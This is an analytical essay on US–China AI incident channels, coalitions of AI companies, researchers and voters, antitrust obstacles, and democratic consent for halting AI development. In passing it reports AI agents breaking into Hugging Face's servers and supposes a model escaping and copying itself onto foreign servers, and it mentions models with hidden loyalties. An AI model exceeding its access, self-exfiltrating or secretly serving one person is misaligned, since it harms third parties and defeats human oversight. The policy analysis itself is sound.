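MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of official talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American AI company, announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use the model to strengthen their own systems, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Both governments could see that such a model would be dangerous if criminals had it. Chinese officials could also see that China's systems had the same kinds of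 weakness and that it could not use the model to find them.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing 37 days after the announcement. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, then said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue.

People in Washington had different reasons for wanting the talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former officials' argument that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could also read that argument, which gave them a reason to disclose as little as possible.

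In July, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed keeping the talks modest, with regular exchanges between technical experts about how to test models and reduce specific risks. Each side would be free to act on what it learned. The analyst Paul Triolo had suggested a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines, but they thought this was too much to expect in the next phase. Red lines might come eventually, after gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust. MacCarthy and Schonander did allow for a commitment by the two sides to contact each other between meetings about urgent events.

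The two governments then moved faster than this advice assumed. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. By the end of the week, Beijing had accepted. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a China–US AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

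The governments described the agreement slightly differently. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House promised the next meeting "by November" and said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list used "AI" throughout. These differences matter little in themselves, but officials who have not agreed on a name for the technology have probably not agreed on what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

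The text was thin because time had been very tight, according to someone close to the negotiations quoted in October in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The same person said the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary said they still had to decide what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it fails to report them. Officials reached agreement within a week of Bessent's proposal partly because they had postponed the questions they might have disagreed about.

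### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods of testing AI models and create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The report mentioned neither a session of the dialogue nor the channel. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as set for that month.

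By 5 December neither government had publicly reported a separate session. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. The two governments have included AI in a larger meeting before. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, citing China's commerce ministry, that the first AI dialogue took place within the September trade talks.

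The Shenzhen meeting produced one claimed agreement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told an interviewer that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. If so, they extended the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and at another spoke only of "major" military actions. A system that picks targets for a single drone might comply with the second rule but break the first. Xinhua's account included Xi's general remark about human control but nothing specific to the military.

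The Shenzhen meeting was also a small test of whether talks on AI could survive a quarrel. On Monday of that week, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, still described a warm meeting, although the chip disputes remained unresolved. That is mildly encouraging, but the two leaders had plenty of other reasons to be polite, including a meeting they expected to hold in December to settle tariffs.

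Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent provided these details in their reports from Shenzhen. The governments may have made private arrangements, but the public record does not specify staff, alert thresholds or rules for replying.

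### What the 1963 hotline had

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with most of these practical matters quickly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington had taken nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments signed an agreement for a direct link on 20 June 1963, and the link went into service 71 days later, on 30 August. 5 December 2026 was also 71 days after the White House announced the AI channel.

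| | Moscow–Washington hotline | US–China AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Start of service | 71 days after signature | No announcement after 71 days |
| Staff | Operators and translators on duty day and night | No public information |
| When to use it | In an emergency, as the leaders judge | No public information |
| Duty on receiving a message | Deliver it promptly to the head of government | No public information |
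| Testing | Operators exchanged test messages every hour | No public information |

The 1963 hotline was a teleprinter link with no telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, so translators could work from an exact text and nobody had to interpret tone of voice. The agreement required each government to deliver messages promptly but didn't require a reply. It also let the leaders decide what counted as an emergency, which suggests that a channel doesn't need detailed thresholds if the people at each end are senior enough.

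The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious use in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message to President Johnson. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, later recalled that an officer telephoned him about it because the line ended at the Pentagon and nobody had extended it to the White House. Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the Americans used the hotline to explain that their aircraft were flying towards the fighting to investigate. Soviet forces in the area could watch the planes and see whether they did what Johnson said they would.

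An AI incident would be harder to report than one involving aircraft, which belong to governments and can be tracked by radar. Private companies build most advanced AI, as Edelman points out, so an American official would first have to learn of the incident from a company that might prefer to keep it quiet. The warning could also reveal what the company's models can do. At the October event, Chan suggested "selective sharing", in which the two governments would start with limited information, including incidents already in the news, and add to it over time. Even these limited exchanges would give the staff practice.

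### Calls that nobody took

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. American officials tried for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts, who did not take the calls, although a direct line had linked the two presidents since 1998. A common explanation is that Chinese officials would not speak until their leaders had decided what to say, and the leaders were still waiting for reports from the military.

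The refusal in February 2023 was different because the Chinese side had received and understood the American request. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister. China's defence ministry declined, and said a few days later that the Americans had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

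Better procedures might have helped in 2001. Governments can arrange in advance for a named duty officer to have permission to say "we have your message, and we are finding out what happened", which would have been better than silence. Procedures would have done little in 2023, because the Chinese government refused the call to show its anger. Some Chinese analysts also argue that crisis lines make American patrols near China's coast safer and so encourage more of them, in which case leaving a line unanswered has some value as a deterrent.

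In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, learned that Chinese commanders feared an American attack. He telephoned his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and he called again in January 2021. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in *Peril* (2021) that Milley reminded Li that they had known each other for five years. This is about the best evidence in the US–China record that an old relationship can help in a crisis, but it is hard to know how much this one helped. Li had a strong interest in listening to Milley anyway, and because no attack came, the Chinese would have learned that Milley was telling the truth even if they had doubted him.

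### Did seven years of talks make the difference?

Supporters of social preparation can read the events of 2026 as support for their view. For seven years, a small group of Americans and Chinese talked about AI and national security when their governments mostly would not. They learned which subjects were safe to raise and kept up relationships across three changes of policy in Washington. When the leaders wanted to talk, both capitals had people who knew the subject and had already heard the other side's objections. The Chinese commentator who wrote about the November agenda had consulted a core participant in Track II talks, so these people are evidently still listened to.

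The other account explains the channel by the leaders and their interests alone. Mythos frightened both governments in April, their leaders agreed to talk in May, and they agreed on a channel in September. Bessent handled it alongside trade negotiations, outside the security circles in which the unofficial dialogue had worked. The idea of a hotline was already 63 years old, so the governments needed no research to come up with it.

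Timing favours the second account. The unofficial talks were already well established in May 2024, and the official meeting in Geneva still failed. By 2026 those talks had continued for two more years, while AI had become able to find serious weaknesses in software that the world depends on. The change in AI was larger, so it is the likelier cause. However, this comparison rests on two cases, and other things had also changed. American officials had learned from Geneva, the United States had a different president, and Chinese models had come closer to American ones.

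Similarities between unofficial proposals and official policy also don't show that one influenced the other. MacCarthy and Schonander recommended in July that the two sides exchange best practices for testing models, and Bessent announced much the same plan in November. But Bessent had already talked about "best practices" in May, and the two writers had called for official talks before that month's summit, so the influence could have run in either direction or neither. Deniability makes influence even harder to trace, because an official who adopts a Track II idea has good reason not to name its source.

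It seems most likely that shared interest decided when the two governments acted, and that the unofficial talks had at most some effect on what they said. The speed of the agreement is weaker evidence against the need for early preparation than it looks, because the agreement did not settle the difficult parts. If officials settle them quickly without visibly using the unofficial groups' earlier work, the talks will have been less necessary than their supporters think. If there is still no agreement after a year on what counts as an incident, sceptics of the talks will have to explain why a strong common interest was not enough.

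### Interest without trust

Edelman says that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has taken place "in a context not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", and that the two governments do not trust each other on AI or on a long list of other issues. Hass likewise expects official talks to advance where both sides see a common vulnerability. Their view is awkward for anyone who argues that early talks are meant to build trust, because both men have spent seven years on unofficial diplomacy and are not sceptical of it.

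The contrast between Kydd and Edelman is partly a matter of wording. In Kydd's sense, a government can trust a rival it dislikes if it believes the rival will cooperate because cooperation plainly serves the rival. Edelman denies that the two governments believe in each other's good intentions. But the basis for a belief affects how long it takes to form. A government may need years of observation to conclude that a rival means well, while a sudden common danger can convince it within weeks that the rival wants to cooperate on that danger.

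If two governments both fear that terrorists will use AI to make a disease, each can expect the other to take a call about it, even if they set up the line late. Early work on that kind of channel is therefore less useful than its advocates suppose, although it may help leaders notice a common interest before an accident makes it obvious.

Believing the message is a separate problem, and it depends on what the caller wants. Suppose that American officials warn Beijing that a model has escaped and is copying itself onto Chinese servers. Let q be the probability that Chinese officials give to the warning being true, H the harm they would prevent by acting if it is, and C the cost of acting, which they pay either way. They should act when qH > C, or

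q > C/H.

Suppose H is 100. If the Americans ask only for a search of server records, which would mean a loss of 1 for China, Chinese officials should agree as long as they think q, the chance that the warning is true, is above 1%. If the Americans ask them to shut down data centres, a loss of 40, q has to exceed 40%. Officials who put q at 10% would search the records but refuse to shut down the data centres.

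The search might then change their minds. If it finds traces that are nine times as likely when the warning is true as when it is false, the odds that the warning is true rise from 1:9 to 1:1. q is then 50%, which makes the shutdown worthwhile. A rival capable of inventing the warning might also be capable of planting the traces, so nine may be too high. Two governments with very little trust could therefore get some use from a channel if the first request were always small and easy to check. They would need to work out such requests beforehand, but technical staff could probably do this in weeks, and an AI advisor could help.

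The joint halt in the opening example is a much harder case. The government proposing it is asking its rival to stop work on the most valuable technology in the world, and a government that was secretly ahead, or planned to keep going, would make the same request. Both sides may have an interest in avoiding a system that neither can control, but each also has an interest in being the only one that continues. A low-stakes first request would not reveal which interest was stronger for the other government. The rival's past conduct and any means of verification already in place would matter a great deal, but the two governments have so far left both out of their talks.

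## Coalitions of companies, researchers and voters

The joint halt in the opening example would need support at home as well as a rival who believed the message. A government that promises to stop AI development has to get its own companies to stop, and researchers and legislators can make that much easier or harder. These groups face a domestic version of the same problem, though they don't have to trust a foreign adversary. A company or employee that acts alone usually suffers for it, but may not if enough others act too.

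### How a coalition gains force

A coalition starts with a demand that all its members can say they share. The demand achieves little if everyone is afraid to go first, so people commit to joining if enough others do. Beyond a certain number, joining is safe because punishing so many people at once would do the other side too much harm. How much the coalition can then achieve depends on whether the other side believes its threat.

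Suppose 100 researchers at an AI company want it to promise never to build a model that secretly takes orders from one executive. They consider signing a public pledge to stop work if the company refuses. The company could fire at most 29 of them without delaying its next model. Five researchers would sign whatever anyone else did. Ten more would sign once they saw five names, and another 15 once they saw 15. The remaining 70 would sign only once there were 30 names, when signing would be safe. The pledge therefore grows from 5 names to 15, then to 30, and then to 100.

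Now suppose that one of the first five has a new mortgage and decides to wait until signing is safe. Four people sign, the ten who need to see a fifth name don't, and the company fires the four. Almost everyone has the same opinions as before, but the coalition has shrunk from 100 people to 4. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that two crowds with nearly identical preferences can behave very differently for this reason.

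A conditional pledge avoids the problem. Someone the researchers trust collects the signatures privately, and the pledge binds nobody until 30 people have signed. Signing is then safe from the start, so all 100 researchers can sign in an afternoon. They still need to believe that the organiser won't leak the list and that their colleagues mean what they sign.

The company will wonder about that too. Let C be what the company would lose by giving in, L what it would lose from a walkout, and q the probability it gives to the walkout actually happening. By the same reasoning as for Chinese officials weighing an American warning, it does better to give in when

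q > C/L.

If C is 10 and L is 50, a 20% chance of a walkout (q = 0.2) is enough. But signing a pledge is much easier than leaving a well-paid job, so a company may put q below 20% for a group that has never acted. A group that has already carried out a smaller threat is more convincing, for the same reason that costly signals work between governments.

### Companies and antitrust law

AI companies already share some information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities in their models. A coalition like this is fairly easy to hold together, because a company that warns the others about an attack gives up little and hears about attacks on them in return.

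Slowing down is harder because a company that does it alone falls behind. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development.

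Two months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, but Amodei wrote that parts of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

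The essay appeared on Saturday 12 September. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by that night the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI had publicly agreed with it. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also said his company would match the commitment on evaluators. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had come out against slowing down two days before.

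The legal difficulty comes from antitrust law, since the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow its own work in the hope that its rivals will follow, but promising them that it will slow down if they do is much riskier. Companies would therefore take a legal risk by making the kind of conditional commitment that made joining safe for the 100 researchers.

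Good intentions are not a reliable defence against antitrust charges. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding among engineers protected the public from unsafe structures. Speaking openly does not necessarily help either. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a public call with investors to invite a rival to collude.

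Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but answered that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes both remarks. They may have been thinking of different steps. Each company can admit its own evaluators without an exemption, but a shared speed limit might well need one.

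Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They hope to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety.

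The suit could easily fail, since the plaintiffs will have to show more than that several executives praised the same essay on the same day. Even so, it can discourage cooperation, because company lawyers will probably advise executives to say less to one another while the case is open. The plaintiffs also cite the July staff statement as an early stage of the alleged coordination. That part of the complaint looks weak, because American law generally protects joint appeals to the government, even by competitors. But employees deciding whether to sign the next statement now have to consider that it may be cited in court.

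Some of the companies' critics doubt that an exemption is needed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one. An American waiver would also leave European competition law in place, and Constantin points out that the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a similar waiver.

Precedents differ on whether legal permission has to be in place early. In 2011, members of Congress introduced a bill to help companies share information about computer attacks, but Congress did not pass a law with an antitrust exemption for such sharing until December 2015. In March 2020, however, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer companies' questions about joint COVID-19 projects within seven days. Permission can come quickly if officials already have a procedure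 and want to use it. An AI advisor could draft a waiver in minutes, but officials would still have to be willing to grant it.

President Trump at first rejected the companies' calls for regulation, but on 29 September he brought together the four companies that the subscribers had sued, along with Meta and Nvidia, to sign a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for four layers of checks on each company, including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board. Trump described it as "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

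Six fierce competitors agreed on a common text 17 days after Amodei's essay, which suggests that coalitions do not always take years. They agreed to police themselves but set no shared limit on speed, so Huang could sign without changing his mind. The companies postponed the part that would have required them to give something up, as the American and Chinese governments did with their incident channel.

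### Technical staff

Forethought proposes a coalition of machine-learning researchers to put pressure on the companies from inside. It thinks these researchers often have more public-spirited motives than their leaders, and that companies would struggle to replace them. The coalition would be an informal union whose members promise to act together if a company crosses any of a few red lines. The union might tell its members to refuse work on a government AI project until the project met certain conditions, or to boycott a company with poor security. It would also advise whistleblowers. Members would pledge individually, which Forethought hopes would keep them from violating antitrust law. Congress exempted ordinary union activity from that law in 1914, but the exemption might not cover a refusal to work over how a model behaves, as opposed to pay or hours.

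Staff have used this kind of power before. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned and the board resigned. He was back within five days. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, which made the threat believable and signing safe for nearly everyone from the start. Nobody had organised the coalition in advance, which counts against the case for early preparation. But the employees were defending their chief executive, and many of them expected to make money from a share sale that his departure put at risk. Researchers who wanted to stop a profitable project would have to sign against their own financial interest.

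In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. A staff coalition at one company can change what that company does without stopping the project, so Forethought has good reason to want a coalition with members from several companies.

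The leverage that such a coalition has will shrink as AI takes over the work. Let a be the share of research that AI does, and suppose a walkout stops only the human share. The company's loss is then L(1 − a), and it gives in when

q > C / [L(1 − a)].

With C at 10 and L at 50, as before, giving in makes sense for the company once it sees a 20% chance of a walkout, if people do all the research. When AI does 60% of the research, that threshold rises to 50%. At 80%, the company would lose no more from a certain walkout than from giving in. Amodei's September essay says progress had sped up since the summer mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors, so a, AI's share of the research, is probably rising.

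The formula assumes that AI keeps working when the people leave. If researchers still have to choose the direction of the work or approve each large experiment, a walkout would hold up the AI systems too. The researchers' leverage would then last longer, and might even grow for a while, because the company would lose more progress per day of delay. But the company would have a strong incentive to automate those jobs first. Forethought warns that its project could backfire, and this is one way that could happen.

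A threat to walk out in response to a seizure of power might also come too late to matter. Forethought's main red lines concern attempts to seize power with AI. These attempts become more dangerous as AI gets stronger, but the researchers lose leverage as that happens. It would make more sense for them to use their leverage early, to get safeguards that would still work after they had lost it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

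OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public on 1 October 2026. The company said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying this. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their concern that the way OpenAI had talked about the firings had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to.

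OpenAI replied the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" that an investigation had uncovered and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI didn't say what information the researchers had shared. Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before he shared it. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting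 safety above its near-term corporate interests.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which rule they allegedly broke. Both sides could be partly right, since a person can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. The effect on any future coalition depends mostly on what the remaining staff believe. Staff who accept the company's account will think they have little to fear if they follow the rules. Those who accept the researchers' account will want to see more names before adding their own, and the example of the 100 researchers shows how much can depend on one cautious person.

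The three had not threatened to strike, and Forethought's coalition did not exist to protect them. But they did have working relationships with METR and with people at other companies. Their successors can read the files, but METR's investigators and the other companies' staff will have to decide again how much to tell them. OpenAI also has a point about trust, since companies are unlikely to let evaluators in if they expect employees to pass on whatever they think best. Rules about what staff may share with outsiders, written before any dispute, would help both sides and would not take years to agree on.

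### The vote on state AI laws

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have put federal broadband money at risk for states that regulated AI. The House of Representatives had passed a stricter version in May, a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. Supporters argued that companies could not reasonably comply with fifty different sets of rules.

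The moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, trade unions, musicians and the populist Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. They had little in common. The attorneys general had consumer-protection laws to enforce, the governors disliked Washington overriding the states, parents worried about chatbots, and musicians wanted to stop AI from imitating their voices. Amodei opposed the moratorium too, because he thought it would leave the country with neither state rules nor a federal policy.

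The vote makes the coalition look bigger than it was. Two days earlier, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had agreed with Ted Cruz, the provision's main sponsor, on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and performers' voices. She abandoned the deal after critics pointed out that another clause might make the exceptions almost worthless. The provision then had too little support to survive, and nobody gained anything by defending it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Many of the 99 senators joined once it was safe, as the last 70 researchers had when they signed.

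The Senate defeated the moratorium about seven weeks after it appeared in the House. The alliance against it formed in that time, but the groups in it were much older. State attorneys general have had a national association since 1907, and Tennessee's musicians had persuaded their state to pass a law on AI imitation in 2024. An AI advisor might have noticed sooner than the songwriters and state prosecutors did that they shared an interest, but it could not have given the songwriters their influence with a senator from Tennessee. Organisations with members and a reputation among politicians had to exist beforehand, but the alliance between them could wait until there was something to oppose.

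The coalition held together in late 2025, when Republican leaders looked for a way to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. This time 36 attorneys general objected, and Congress left the measure out. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order didn't need a vote in Congress, so the coalition could not use its support there to stop it.

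That same month Blackburn announced plans for a single national rulebook on AI, with protections for children and creators. This was consistent with her argument in July that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections. The alliance had included both people who specifically wanted the states to regulate AI and people who wanted it regulated by any level of government, and the 1 July vote had not required them to choose between those positions.

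*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Congress still had no consensus on AI legislation, though members of both parties were negotiating in the Senate Commerce Committee. Later that month, *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) described an appeal from 26 attorneys general of both parties, who urged Congress to legislate on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition. The two earlier letters, with 40 and 36 signatures, each opposed a measure, while this one asked for one, which is usually harder to agree on, so the lower count does not show a steady decline in support. The midterm elections in November are poor evidence either way, because voters chose between candidates for many reasons and no ballot included a question on whether federal law should override state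 AI laws. The alliance seems to have lasted as a way to block measures, without becoming a majority for any particular law.

### Asking for something before there is a plan

A coalition needs a demand, and somebody has to work out what it should be. People cannot usefully organise to demand a halt that nobody has defined. If the demand comes from research and policy design, then social preparation depends on intellectual analysis and is open to the same objections.

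One reply to the obsolescence objection is that people can gather allies around broad, minimal demands now and leave the details until later, when an AI advisor may be able to write them better than anyone could today. On this view, the objection is a reason to do less drafting now and more recruiting.

People with different views could sign the July staff statement because, as Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it asked for ways to coordinate in future and left the current pace alone. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but The Decoder reports that he signed because he would rather have a planned approach than a panicked one. John Schulman, who also signed, mainly wanted more people to recognise the need for coordination, and would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms before the government does. The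 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a conditional ban in a few lines of text, attracted more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

People who agree that AI development should slow down start to disagree when someone proposes a specific number. Rival chief executives endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, before anyone had settled how much slower the pace should be. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. As a first step, Anthropic said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Häggström wants development to stop altogether, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026)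 he was almost speechless at how little this was. If six more generations of models separate us from dangerous capabilities, an assumption he calls optimistic, six such pauses would add at most 84 days. Someone who worries more about losing to China might think 84 days too many, though both that person and Häggström could have supported the general call for a slower pace in September.

Minimal demands cause a different problem for the researchers' coalition, because its members have to know when to act. Forethought suggests, as a red line, that developers should train their models to follow American law and to refuse to help with blatant seizures of power, and that outsiders should be able to verify this. Few researchers would object, but verifying it requires being able to tell whether a model has a hidden loyalty, which is an unsolved technical problem. Without a test, members would argue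 about whether the company had crossed the line, and a company that expected this would put q very low. The coalition therefore needs to do more analysis before making a threat than it would before issuing a petition.

The opponents of the moratorium avoided this difficulty because the other side had written the bill. Its text defined exactly what they opposed, and the date of the vote gave them a deadline. A coalition for a joint halt would not have these unusual advantages. Its members would have to agree on who stops, what counts as stopping and how anyone would check. An AI advisor could write those terms overnight, but the members would be reading them for the first time, and many would discover, as Blackburn's allies did, that they had wanted different things.

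Companies and researchers might do better to agree on a procedure early. One example is Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Companies would need to decide in advance only who is allowed to look, not which results would be alarming. The proposal took only a little analysis, and it would still be useful if an AI advisor produced better plans, because someone would have to check whether companies were following them. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord calls for outside evaluators at all six companies that signed it. None of the six has promised the others that it will stop if the evaluators find something wrong, and such a promise might be risky under antitrust law.

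## Public consent and why good advice carries no authority

Voters were the last obstacle in the opening example. Many had never heard of a joint halt and suspected a trick. The AI advisor might be able to prove to them that its plan is correct, but many political philosophers would say this still doesn't give anyone the right to impose it.

Legitimacy can be normative, meaning the right to decide for others, or descriptive, meaning their belief that one has that right. A president who wins with secretly forged ballots may have only descriptive legitimacy. One who wins an honest election that half the country thinks was stolen has normative legitimacy but little descriptive legitimacy. A joint halt needs descriptive legitimacy to last, because voters who think their government had no right to agree to it will elect someone who promises to cancel it. Whether the government may impose the halt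 at all is a normative question.

### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagines someone answering an expert who claims the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know exactly what you should have for lunch, and you may be foolish to ignore her, but she can't order you to eat it. Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy."

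Estlund argues that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, so that step can't be defended by saying that political decisions matter too much to leave to people who know less. Reasonable people may agree that some of them know more about politics than others and still disagree about which ones. They could disagree in the same way about which company's AI to put in charge and whose values it should have.

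This reply is weaker against an AI than against a human elite. If an AI predicted the effects of new laws better than any ministry for ten years, a reasonable person would find it hard to deny its skill. But a forecasting record can't show whether a country should accept slower medical progress in return for a lower risk of catastrophe, and people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about that.

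Estlund does care about results. He compares democracy to a jury. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials find the truth more often than chance would. But a vigilante who correctly identifies a murderer still has no right to punish him.

### Why nobody else can consent for you

Consenting, promising and authorising change what people may do to one another. If you consent to an operation, a surgeon may do something that would otherwise be an assault. The power to consent exists to give you control over what happens to you, and you would lose that control if a stranger could consent for you. The consent therefore has to come from you or from somebody you have chosen to act for you.

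Even if an AI advisor could predict with 99% accuracy which patients would agree to an operation, the hospital would still have to ask them. An accurate prediction is evidence of what a patient would say, but it isn't consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about the imaginary agreements in political theory, writing that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If an AI advisor worked out exactly which treaty two countries would sign, neither country would yet have promised anything.

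People have to give consent themselves, however capable AI becomes, and this is the strongest part of the case that AI cannot supply it. But a patient can sign a consent form in a minute, so advocates of social preparation also need to show why public consent would take much longer. If it takes years, that must be because people need years to understand a proposal, argue about it and trust whoever is asking.

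Authority doesn't always require consent. Doctors operate on unconscious patients without asking when waiting could be fatal. Estlund describes a flight attendant who, after a plane crash, orders a passenger to help with the injured. He thinks the order can bind the passenger even if the passenger refuses, because refusing would be wrong. A government in a fast-moving AI crisis might claim the same kind of authority. But everyone at the crash can see the wreckage, while in an AI crisis people may disagree about whether there is any danger, and the government may be keeping the evidence secret.

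A public could consent to emergency measures in advance, much as patients who expect to be unconscious can leave instructions. A legislature might decide now that the government may halt the training of new AI models for 90 days if independent evaluators report certain dangers, and that only another vote can extend the halt. The government would then have permission before the crisis, and voters would have had time to object. Voters wouldn't need to know the details of the eventual plan, so an AI advisor could still write it later.

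### Could a public put an AI in charge?

Estlund's argument allows a public to authorise an AI to decide, much as parliaments already let central banks set interest rates. If an elected parliament let an AI set fishing quotas, and could take the power back, one vote could cover thousands of later decisions, and the AI's authority would come from parliament and not from its intelligence.

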